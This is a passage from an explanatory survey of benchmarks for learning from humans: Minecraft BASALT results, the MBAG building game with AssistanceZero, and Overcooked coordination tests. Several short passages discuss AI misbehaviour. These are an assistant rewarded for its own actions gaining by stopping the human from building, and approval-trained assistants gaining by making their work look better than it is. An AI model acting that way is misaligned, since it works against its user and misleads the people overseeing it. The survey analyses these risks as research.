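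The waterfall task also exposed a weakness of behaviour cloning, the organisers' baseline method. In 2021 the cloned agent learned to walk up to existing waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but usually didn't make its own. Pouring out the bucket is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings, so an agent that copies their typical actions rarely does it.

### Rules that allow almost anything

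Entrants could script the agent's moves, pay people to label data, or write a reward function by hand if they thought they could manage it. Shah and colleagues wanted the contest to match the real world as closely as possible, and they reasoned that the real world doesn't restrict how someone builds an AI system.

They did ban one thing, taking extra information out of the simulator, even during training. For example, a team could not use the game's own record of whether the agent was in a village as a training reward, even if the finished agent would never see that record. Somebody building a household robot can't look up the true state of the kitchen. Teams also could not have the game produce thousands of labelled pictures of trees to train an image recogniser. They could label screenshots by hand, however, and the winners of both contests used thousands of hand-labelled images.

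To catch cheating, the organisers reran the finalists' training code. Each rerun could use up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. People had to be able to give the feedback after at most half an hour of instruction. In 2022 the computing was limited to a single Nvidia K80, already an old graphics card, and teams could upload at most 30 megabytes of their own data and models. Limits like these also stopped teams from winning simply by training the largest network or buying the most feedback. The scores came from the agents that teams had submitted, and the retrained agents only had to behave similarly.

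### 2021: three methods, each good at something different

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The organisers used the rating system TrueSkill to turn the judges' choices into scores, then rescaled the scores so that the average for each task was 0.

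The top three teams were almost level overall, at 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the behaviour-cloning baseline got −0.21. KAIROS led on waterfalls with 2.81, obsidian on caves with 1.07 and NotYourRL on animal pens with 1.59. KAIROS owed its win entirely to waterfalls, since it averaged −0.05 over the other three tasks, compared with 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. The organisers thought a second round of judging might well have ranked the three differently. No team made much progress on houses, where all scores fell between −0.12 and 0.18.

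*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the KAIROS agent. A hand-written state machine, a set of rules for switching between routines, ran the whole task. It relied on a neural network, trained on about 82,000 images labelled by people, that sorted what was on the screen into twelve categories, such as caves, mountains and animals. A second network, trained to copy the movements in the demonstrations, controlled walking. People wrote most of the other routines, including one that ended the episode as soon as the first network detected with high confidence that the agent was in a cave. The judges also voted this agent the most human-like.

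The Obsidian team used far less hand-written code. Its method, inverse Q-learning, uses demonstrations to learn a single function that represents both a reward and a policy. The team applied it to all four tasks with only small changes. With a memory in its network, the agent also learned to stay near a new waterfall and end the episode there, while agents without a memory tended to wander off.

NotYourRL planned to train an agent by imitation and then improve it with a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons between clips to predict which one people would prefer. The team ran out of time to collect comparisons from people, so it generated them by rule. The rules ranked clips of humans above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but training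 on it did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team therefore submitted the agent trained by imitation alone.

With labels like those, 80% accuracy is not very impressive, because a network could reach it by learning how human play differs from clumsy machine play, without learning anything about pens or waterfalls. The team suspected something similar and thought that real human feedback would help. So the episode is weak evidence against learning from comparisons. It does show that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of its usefulness, especially when the comparisons are easy.

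None of the top teams used the live human feedback that the rules allowed, so in its first year the contest mostly tested how well teams could use recorded demonstrations and labelled images.

### Why so few people took part

About 300 people registered for BASALT in 2021 and made 271 submissions. MineRL Diamond, a sister contest whose Minecraft tasks did have reward functions, drew about 450 people and 1,190 submissions. Only about five BASALT teams built something other than a variation on the baseline.

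Shah and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, but one follows from the design. Without a reward function, entrants found it hard to judge whether a change to their agent had helped. The organisers set up a public leaderboard to help with this, based on comparisons by entrants and volunteers, but it collected too few comparisons to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. The submission system was also awkward, and teams could not try out ideas quickly because even FindCave was hard.

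The original proposal had suggested a way around part of this problem. A team could test its code on a Minecraft task that does have a reward, such as chopping down trees, and have a program play the human judge. Given two clips τ₁ and τ₂ with total rewards R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), the program prefers the first with probability

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(β·R(τ₁)) / [exp(β·R(τ₁)) + exp(β·R(τ₂))],

where β sets how reliably it picks the better clip. If β is 1 and the first clip earns two points more than the second, the program prefers it 88% of the time. This is a good way to find bugs, but it can't show whether the waterfalls are getting any prettier.

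Realism makes some of this difficulty unavoidable, but a benchmark has to attract researchers, and this one asked them to work nearly blind.

### 2022: scripts win by a wide margin

The organisers of the second contest tried to make entry easier. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI helped supply over 600 hours of demonstrations, along with VPT, a large network already trained on videos to play Minecraft. The organisers also added a practice task, making a diamond shovel, that had a reward function. But the game became harder to operate. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, agents now had the same screen and controls as a human player, so they had to open a menu to craft anything.

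The number of teams rose from 37 to 63, and submissions nearly doubled, to 504. But the number of teams that did more than resubmit the baseline stayed about the same, and the organisers concluded that most of the newcomers had less experience.

This time the organisers included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random. The table shows them with some of the teams.

| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
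|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Behaviour cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
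| Random play | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The text of the retrospective gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which would put it close to the humans. That must be a mistake, because its four task scores average 0.73. Scores from the two years can't be compared, since they depend on which other agents took part.

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. It used a version of VPT for the walking, and image recognisers trained on nearly 26,000 labelled pictures to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. It used hand-written code for most of the rest. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of key presses for the pillars, the walls and the door.

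The scores fit that division of labour. GoUp came closest to the humans on waterfalls and houses, where a script can complete much of the task once the agent has found a good place. On caves, where the whole task is to find one, UniTeam beat GoUp without task-specific scripts. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the person had done next. It searched again when the two situations diverged, or after 128 steps.

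The third-place team, voggite, improved the behaviour-cloning baseline but also wrote some rules by hand. For example, once the agent had poured out its water, a rule made it start climbing down the mountain to take a picture.

The KAIROS team won in 2021 with a state machine. In 2022 it followed the spirit of the contest by training its agent on demonstrations and on people's preferences between videos. It scored −0.36, slightly below the behaviour-cloning baseline. KABasalt also tried to learn a reward from preferences and scored −0.38. Both teams won research prizes, which the organisers had created because they expected a team could do well on the leaderboard while ignoring the point of the contest.

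These two results don't show that preferences are useless. Both teams had a few months and a small budget, and they spent much of their effort getting reinforcement learning to work with a network as large as VPT. Most agents were also so bad that they were hard to tell apart, and judges called 44% of the comparisons on the pen and house tasks a draw.

### Where agents stand now

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results on the 2022 test worlds. The paper's agent, Mirror, has two parts. A video model, trained on nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft recordings and then on the BASALT demonstrations, generates a short clip of what a skilled player would do next. A second network predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that clip. Over five hours of practice in the game, the agent tried these predictions and the network learned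 from what happened on the screen. The network needs no reward and no record of which keys the human players pressed.

| Task | Mirror, from video alone | Mirror, with recorded key presses | UniTeam | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

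Learned agents now do nearly as well as people on the cave task. On the waterfall task, Mirror matches or slightly outperforms GoUp's scripts, but with only eleven test worlds, the difference between 36% and 45% is probably a single waterfall. No learned agent in the comparison built a pen or a house, including four recent Minecraft models that take instructions in words.

Limited memory may be part of the reason. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the fine-tuned VPT baseline's failures at waterfalls, pens and houses to the short stretch of recent play available to the model. An agent that has forgotten where it started a wall will have trouble finishing it. This explanation fits obsidian's 2021 result, in which a network with memory did better on waterfalls.

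Mirror also had resources that no contest entrant could have used. Its video model took about 4,700 hours to train on H200 chips, which are far faster than the K80 that the 2022 finalists had for 96 hours. However, those finalists were given VPT, which was also expensive to train.

These percentages also measure something different from the contest scores, which came from human judges' comparisons. Ryu and colleagues set their own pass criteria and scored the 2022 agents from old recordings. An attempt at the waterfall task passes if the agent pours out the water and ends the episode with the waterfall in view, regardless of how it looks. GoUp's houses pass 91% of the time, close to the human figure, but the judges in 2022 gave them 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the two humans. No agent built since 2022 appears to have been judged in the original way, so we don't know how close Mirror would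 come to the human scores.

### Whether scripts defeat the purpose

When the contest was announced, critics objected that the tasks were fairly simple and that someone might solve them with handcrafted rewards and rules that would be no use on anything harder. The organisers admitted that this worried them a little. They had considered how they would script each task themselves and had dropped a couple of candidates that looked too easy. They predicted that rules would not be enough for the remaining tasks unless a team put so much work into them that learning from demonstrations would have been quicker.

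The prediction was mostly wrong, as agents built largely on hand-written code won both contests. The 2022 winner finished far ahead of every entry that relied on learning. Four years later, that winner's scripts still build houses that no learned agent in Ryu and colleagues' comparison can build.

No script came near human level, and GoUp fell short on the parts of the tasks that are hard to write down. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, broke the judges' answers down by question and found that GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. This is good evidence for having human judges, who could see that the waterfalls the rules produced weren't beautiful. It is weaker evidence that the contest rewarded learning what people want, since an agent could win by a wide margin without learning it.

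Both winners learned from thousands of images that people had labelled, but those labels only taught the agent to recognise a cave or a patch of flat ground. The programmers had already read the task description and decided what the agent should do when it found one.

One critic suggested keeping the task secret from the designers, so that the agent would have to learn it entirely from demonstrations or a description. The organisers replied that people who deploy AI systems do know the task in advance, and that the competition shouldn't ban strategies that would work in practice. That is reasonable for a machine with one job, but not for an assistant, whose designers can't know what each user will want on a given day. In BASALT as it ran, the agent is alone in its world and has nobody to watch or help. Shah and colleagues hoped that later versions would include agents that join a public Minecraft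 server, work out what the other players are building and help with it.

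## A building game in which the assistant must infer the goal

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), a human and an assistant build a house together on a small plot of land. Both can place and break blocks, but only the human sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the human builds while helping to build it. Laidlaw and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley developed both MBAG and AssistanceZero, an algorithm for training assistants to play it.

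Like BASALT, the game allows many goals in one world. Because a blueprint is easy to write down, the game also has an exact reward function, which BASALT lacks. The difficulty is finding out which blueprint the human has.

### Three requirements

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with many possible goals that still had structure, as real preferences do. They also wanted the assistant to have several ways of helping that require different amounts of knowledge about the goal, and they wanted academic groups to be able to afford to train agents in the game.

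The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal parameters θ are a full grid of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at about 10^400, which is the number of ways to fill 400 locations with ten types of block. Earlier assistance games had around ten goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small flat grid. An assistant can track the probability of each of ten goals using Bayes' rule, but it can't do this for 10^400 goals, so it has to learn what houses are generally like.

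The assistant can infer the goal only because houses have structure. Walls run in straight lines and roofs follow a pattern, so a few blocks narrow down where many others go. If every arrangement of blocks were equally likely, the assistant would learn about only one location from each block the human placed, which would not help it predict the rest.

The houses come from a dataset related to the platform in Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019). Participants in that project could build any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit a 9 × 8 × 8 space. Each episode takes its goal from this dataset, so the assistant trains on far fewer than the 10^400 houses that could exist. The researchers set some houses aside for testing, so memorising the training houses isn't enough.

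Digging a foundation is the easiest job for the second requirement. Once the human has outlined the floor, the assistant can clear the inside while knowing very little about what will be built there. To add the final decorations, it needs specific knowledge of the blueprint.

The game also has a version in which players must collect their blocks from a supply at one side of the plot. Laidlaw and colleagues gave players unlimited blocks instead, because otherwise the assistant could help just by fetching them. Fetching requires almost no knowledge of the goal, so removing it makes it harder for the assistant to score well without learning about the house.

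To reduce the computing power needed, the researchers wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and needs only one processor core. It can also connect to the real game, so people can play with an assistant trained in the simulator.

At each step a player can do nothing, move one location, or place or break a block within reach. Both players see all the blocks and who last changed each location. An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps. The players can't talk, whereas the CraftAssist bots could chat with people in text.

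### What a block is worth

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current blocks s into the goal θ. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, the reward for the step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

which is the reduction in distance. A correct action earns +1 and a wrong one −1. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts its own description of the rewards.)

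Suppose a wall still lacks five blocks and everything else is right. The players then make three moves, one at a time.

| Move | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human places a stone block that the blueprint calls for | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| The assistant puts a block on top, where the blueprint has air | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The human breaks that block | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The rewards add up to 1, the drop from five missing blocks to four. Before discounting, the total equals the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whatever happened in between. An assistant therefore can't collect points by knocking down a wall and rebuilding it, as the vacuum robot did with its dirt.

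However, the total leaves out the human's effort. In the example, the human spent one of two moves undoing a mistake, but the sum would be the same if the human had placed one block and the assistant had done nothing. A person who could finish the house alone would eventually collect the same undiscounted total without help. Help is valuable during training because the discount factor of 0.95 makes a block placed now worth more than the same block placed later. Laidlaw and colleagues count the human's actions separately when they score an assistant.

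Under the definition above, someone who places the wrong type of block where the blueprint has a block should lose a point, because somebody must break it before placing the right one. However, Laidlaw and colleagues give the reward as 0 in their appendix.

### Why PPO ends up doing almost nothing

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning method. It runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. A PPO agent easily builds the houses when it can see the blueprint.

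Without the blueprint, the assistant hardly builds. Placing a block has a positive expected immediate reward only if the block is more likely to earn +1 than −1, which is rarely the case for an untrained assistant that picks locations and block types almost at random. The clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks loses points, so the assistant learns to build little or nothing. It then has few chances to learn when placing a block would be right.

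The reward is also very noisy, because it includes points from the human's moves, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about a hidden blueprint will sometimes be wrong. The long episodes make it even harder to tell which actions earned which rewards.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several fixes. They removed the network's memory, then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, then added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They tested each version on 1,000 episodes with unseen houses. The assistant's partner was a human model trained by behaviour cloning, one of eight human models the paper compares.

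| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and reward for its own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and a signal for the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
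| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The small differences between the PPO versions may not mean much. In the appendix's longer list of variants, what looks like the 3.5% version built 0.0% of the house. Some variants moved the house further from the blueprint. One of these had a share of −14.4%, and the pair completed only 62.4% of the house. The door-opening game described earlier could not have produced a negative share, because opening a wrong door did no harm there.

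Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions makes the reward less noisy, but the two players no longer share a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Separating the prediction from the action

AssistanceZero builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and favours the moves that turn out well. For every simulated move, the search requires the next state and the reward. In chess these follow from the rules, but in MBAG they depend on the hidden blueprint, because it determines where blocks belong and what the human will do next.

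AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict the missing information. AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the human's next action and the blueprint, assigning a probability to every block type at each location.

During a simulation, the search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, works out the resulting blocks, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprint. Suppose the network gives a location a 70% chance of stone, 20% of air and 10% of wood. If the wrong type scores 0, the expected reward for placing stone there is

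0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5.

With a 30% chance of stone and 60% of air, the same block would have an expected reward of −0.3, so the assistant should wait or work somewhere else. The search also looks further ahead, so it can account for what the human's next few moves are likely to reveal.

The search scores the two players' blocks differently. People mostly place blocks that belong in the house, so a simulated human block is evidence about the blueprint, and the network updates its prediction before the search scores that block. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so its blocks provide no evidence, and the search scores them with the prediction from before the update. The updated prediction would give the same result on average, but with more noise, because it depends on which human action the search sampled.

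Training alternates between playing 256 copies of the game at once and updating the network to match the actions that the search preferred, the rewards that followed, the human model's actions and the true blueprint. The blueprint is available as a target only during training. It provides a correct answer for every location at every step, even when the assistant is playing badly, whereas PPO has to learn mainly from the noisy reward.

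Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO fails because it must learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time. Their appendix partly supports this. When they also trained PPO to predict the blueprint, its best version fell from 7.2% of the house to 2.8%, so a goal predictor alone isn't enough. AssistanceZero probably does better because its search uses the predictions to choose actions.

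The assistant doesn't need the search after training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off and used only the network's action probabilities, the results hardly changed, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the test. However, by the settings in the appendix, AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO, and its search ran 100 simulations before each action. More training might have helped PPO somewhat, but nothing in its results suggests it would have reached 27%.

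In a separate set of tests, removing the network's memory cut AssistanceZero's share from 25.2% to −0.6%. This is some evidence that an assistant must infer the goal to do well in MBAG, because an assistant without memory could also have learned habits that suit every house. The comparison is weaker than a full uninformative-feedback test because the memoryless assistant could still see the blocks already standing, and it may have failed for some other reason. A better control, which Laidlaw and colleagues don't report, would be an assistant trained with a human who builds at random.

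AssistanceZero is also not guaranteed to find a good assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have proved guarantees for their repeated game, which is simpler because each player takes only one action per round. Their algorithms eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, and most computer scientists believe these two classes of problems are different. But the computing time of these algorithms grows with the number of possible goals, so they would be impractical with 10^400 goals.

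### Comparison with autocomplete and imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues also examined how an assistant trained through an assistance game compares with one trained the way language models usually are. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict human-written text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to copy good examples of an assistant's replies.

The pretrained assistant uses a network trained on 10,000 episodes of a human model building houses. The network learned to predict the human model's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as the coding tool GitHub Copilot suggests what a programmer is about to type. The assistant acts when it is confident about the human's next move, and otherwise mostly does nothing. The researchers made the SFT assistant by training the same network further on recordings of an experienced player helping people build.

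The human model in this comparison was a better builder than the one in the PPO tests, because it combined imitation with planning. The numbers in the two tables therefore aren't comparable.

| Assistant's training | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
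| Pretraining and SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With the AssistanceZero assistant, the human model needed 66 fewer actions (27%), well outside the margin of error of 11. Completion rose from 90.0% to 92.6%, but this gain is about as large as its margin of error and could be luck.

The SFT assistant had very little data to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes with five people, and the experienced player helped in only nine of them. They tried 540 combinations of settings and kept the one whose assistant built the largest share of the house, but nine episodes are few for learning how to help with houses that differ this much. A larger collection might have produced a much better assistant.

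However, the assistance game started from the same recordings. The researchers used all 18 episodes to build the human model, and AssistanceZero then practised with that model for millions of steps. An assistant that imitates an expert has no such way to get more practice from a small dataset. This difference seems relevant to judging the result, since recordings of skilled helpers are scarce in most other settings too.

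AssistanceZero also had the advantage of training with the same human model that the researchers used in the test, so these results can't show whether it would help anyone else.

### Sixteen people and sixteen houses

The researchers therefore tested the assistants with sixteen people. Each participant got a different house from the test set and built it five times. They first built it alone for practice, then once each alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an experienced human player who wasn't one of the researchers. Laidlaw and colleagues report that none of the three assistants had seen the houses before.

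Participants saw the blueprint as transparent blocks laid over the game. Someone who builds the same house five times will get faster, so each of the sixteen participants did the four conditions in a different order. They weren't told anything about the assistants, including whether the assistants differed.

After each build with an assistant, participants rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5. The margins are 90% confidence intervals.

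| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). So the assistant's skill carried over, at least in part, from the simulated partner to real people. This is the paper's most important result, because the simulations could not have established it. The study is small, but the gap between 1.7 and 3.1 is large compared with the margins of error. The experienced human's lead over AssistanceZero is less certain, though it leaves room for better algorithms.

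Participants especially liked how the assistant handled corrections. In one recording, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too tall. When the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps break the rest. In another, the human starts a roof and moves on to a different part of the house while the assistant continues the roof. The assistant learned these behaviours in training, without Laidlaw and colleagues programming them.

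A correction reveals more in the wall example than in the block-stacking game of Lazarski and Fisac, where the human sometimes can't stop the robot from building the wrong shape because the human's best move also suits that shape. In MBAG, a person who wanted the taller wall would have no reason to break its top row, so a single broken block is strong evidence that they don't want it. The people in the study could therefore correct the assistant just by continuing to build sensibly, without learning how it interprets their moves.

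### What the game leaves out

Every goal in MBAG is a small house, and the person knows exactly what it looks like from the start. A blueprint makes exact scoring possible with real people, but it also means participants were carrying out an assigned goal, with no tastes of their own to discover and no reason to change their minds halfway through. The results don't show how AssistanceZero would do with someone with only a vague idea of the house they want.

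The lack of language is another large gap. A person with a human helper would probably say that the walls are too tall. Without chat, the assistant can't ask questions either, so it can learn only by watching what the human builds or how they react to a block. The game can test whether an assistant waits for evidence, but not whether it asks questions at the right time.

The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual next stage after SFT. In RLHF, people compare a model's replies, and the model learns to produce replies they would prefer. But Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero only with pretraining and SFT. They explain that in RLHF for language models, people usually compare single replies, and the equivalent in MBAG would be comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements,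 and people can't judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

That is a good reason not to compare single actions, but people could compare longer clips, as they do in other work on learning from human feedback. They might watch two clips that start from the same half-built house and choose the one in which the assistant helped more. The partner's behaviour would add noise, and the comparisons would cost money, but the experiment seems possible. Until somebody runs it, the results show that an assistance game beat imitation from a small dataset, but not that it beats RLHF.

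MBAG also can't test one of the main arguments for assistance games, that they remove the incentive to deceive. An assistant trained on people's approval can gain by making its work look better than it is. The AssistanceZero assistant trains on the true blueprint, so it gets no reward for fooling the human. But both players in MBAG can see every block, and the human can compare them with the blueprint, so an assistant trained by any method would have little opportunity to deceive. Testing this argument would require tasks in which the human can't fully check the assistant's work.

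### Later work

The game's code is public, and PyPI (2025), the index of Python packages, lists a release from October 2025, but few people seem to have used the game. The one clear case is BlockAssist, from Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised machine learning. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that starts out knowing only the game's basic commands. After each episode, BlockAssist uses the recording to train an updated version, which the player can share online. This would be an interesting test of whether an assistant can adapt to one person, but Gensyn published no measurements of how much the assistant helped. Gensyn has since stopped maintaining BlockAssist.

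The company also tried the idea on programming. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes an assistant, made of two models, that works beside a user on short coding problems. A fixed language model writes the suggestions. A smaller model controls when and how to offer them, and it learns this from the lines the user keeps, changes or deletes. Gensyn calls it a research prototype and gives no results for it either.

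Other research on assistance has returned to smaller worlds or adopted different objectives. *MindZero* (2026) uses a grid in which a person wants to join two blocks of particular colours and a helper has to infer which ones. The helper is scored on how much faster the person finishes. A helper that commits too early can lose a lot of time working towards the wrong pair, so the game tests the same trade-off between waiting and acting, but with far fewer possible goals.

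*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment, roughly how much the user can achieve next. Empowerment stands in for the unknown reward, so the assistant doesn't have to infer the goal. In MBAG, such an assistant might dig the foundation and leave the decorations to the human. Nobody appears to have tried this there, or to have published a score for any algorithm not in the original MBAG paper.

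## Overcooked and the question of whether a cooperation benchmark measures cooperation

The assistant in MBAG has to find out what its partner wants, but both players in the kitchen game Overcooked know from the start that the goal is to deliver as many soups as they can. The difficulty is working with someone whose habits are unfamiliar. An assistant needs this skill too, because knowing which soup someone is making helps little if the two cooks keep blocking each other. Overcooked became one of the most popular tests of this skill after 2019, but a 2025 re-examination argued that agents mostly fail there for a reason that has little to do with cooperation.

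### Five kitchens

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and take it to a serving point, which earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The game has five standard layouts.

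| Layout | What makes it awkward |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tiny space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to travel round a ring without meeting head-on |
| Forced Coordination | The cooks can't collide, but neither can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round it |

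### Training with a model of people

Programs that play Go become very strong through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, and then beat people they have never played before. Carroll and colleagues thought this worked because Go is competitive, so a program benefits when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, a mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, an agent makes a choice that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but its partner makes the wrong choice and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

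To test the idea, they recorded about 16 games per layout played by pairs of people, split the recordings in half, and trained a human model on each half by behaviour cloning. One model served as the training partner for a human-aware agent. The other was kept out of that agent's training and stood in for a person during the test. The comparison agents trained only with each other, either in plain self-play or in a small population that regularly replaced its worst member with an altered copy of its best.

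The agents trained without human data did very well when paired with agents like themselves. They did far worse with the human stand-in, where they struggled to match even the behaviour-cloned model. The human-aware agent did better, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner, which worked well only when it had an exact model of its partner. When it used the other human model, it got stuck in loops.

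They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom cooked with one type of agent in all five layouts. The human-aware agent beat both rivals in three layouts and was about level with the better one in the other two. Overall, its lead was statistically significant over self-play (p = .01) and over the population (p < .01). However, the researchers had removed 41 games because the recording was broken or the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Removing them is reasonable, but people do sometimes test a new machine by getting in its way, so the lead over self-play is less secure than it looks with those games removed.

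The agents' behaviour helps explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the rival agents usually acted as if everyone would travel in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

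Carroll and colleagues mentioned another possible explanation. Their human model acted more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited from seeing a wider range of situations rather than from the model's resemblance to a person. They thought this unlikely, because the population and the planner should both have coped with unusual situations but had the same trouble.

### The gap between self-play and cross-play

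Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, returned to this possibility. They used a test that needs no people. A researcher trains the same algorithm several times, changing only the random seed, and then mixes the resulting agents. If J(π_i, π_j) is the average score when an agent from run i cooks with one from run j, then

SP = average of J(π_i, π_i), XP = average of J(π_i, π_j) for i ≠ j, gap = SP − XP.

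SP is the self-play score and XP is the cross-play score. If agents from two runs of the same algorithm can't work together, they will probably do no better with an unfamiliar partner.

Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of a gap. Some runs may have trained badly. The agents may have incompatible conventions, such as going round the ring in opposite directions. Or the agents' plans may be compatible, but a partner with slightly different timing leads an agent into a situation it never met in training, and it freezes. This last cause is a lack of state coverage, meaning that the agent trained on too narrow a range of situations.

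To measure how much state coverage mattered, the researchers trained ten agents in the usual way and another ten with extra starting states. For the second group, they paired the agents with each other, recorded some games and saved every tenth state. Each agent then went back to self-play, but its episodes began from randomly chosen saved states. They did this ten times during training. No two agents from different runs trained together, so they could not agree on a convention directly.

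| Layout | Usual SP | Usual XP | Gap | SP with extra states | XP with extra states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely due to poor state coverage, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. "Largely" is accurate for Forced Coordination, where the extra states closed 87% of the gap, and fair for Counter Circuit, where they closed 58%. But in Coordination Ring they closed only 40%, leaving most of the gap.

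That remainder isn't necessarily a coordination problem either. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled and no pair failed completely, but the self-play score also rose, because some agents found a faster strategy worth about 300 points. A fast agent with a slow partner will score less than it does with its own copy, even if the two agree about everything. The averages can't separate this difference in speed from a disagreement about which way to walk. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested, so the experiment doesn't show how any of them would do with a new partner.

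### How far to trust the gap

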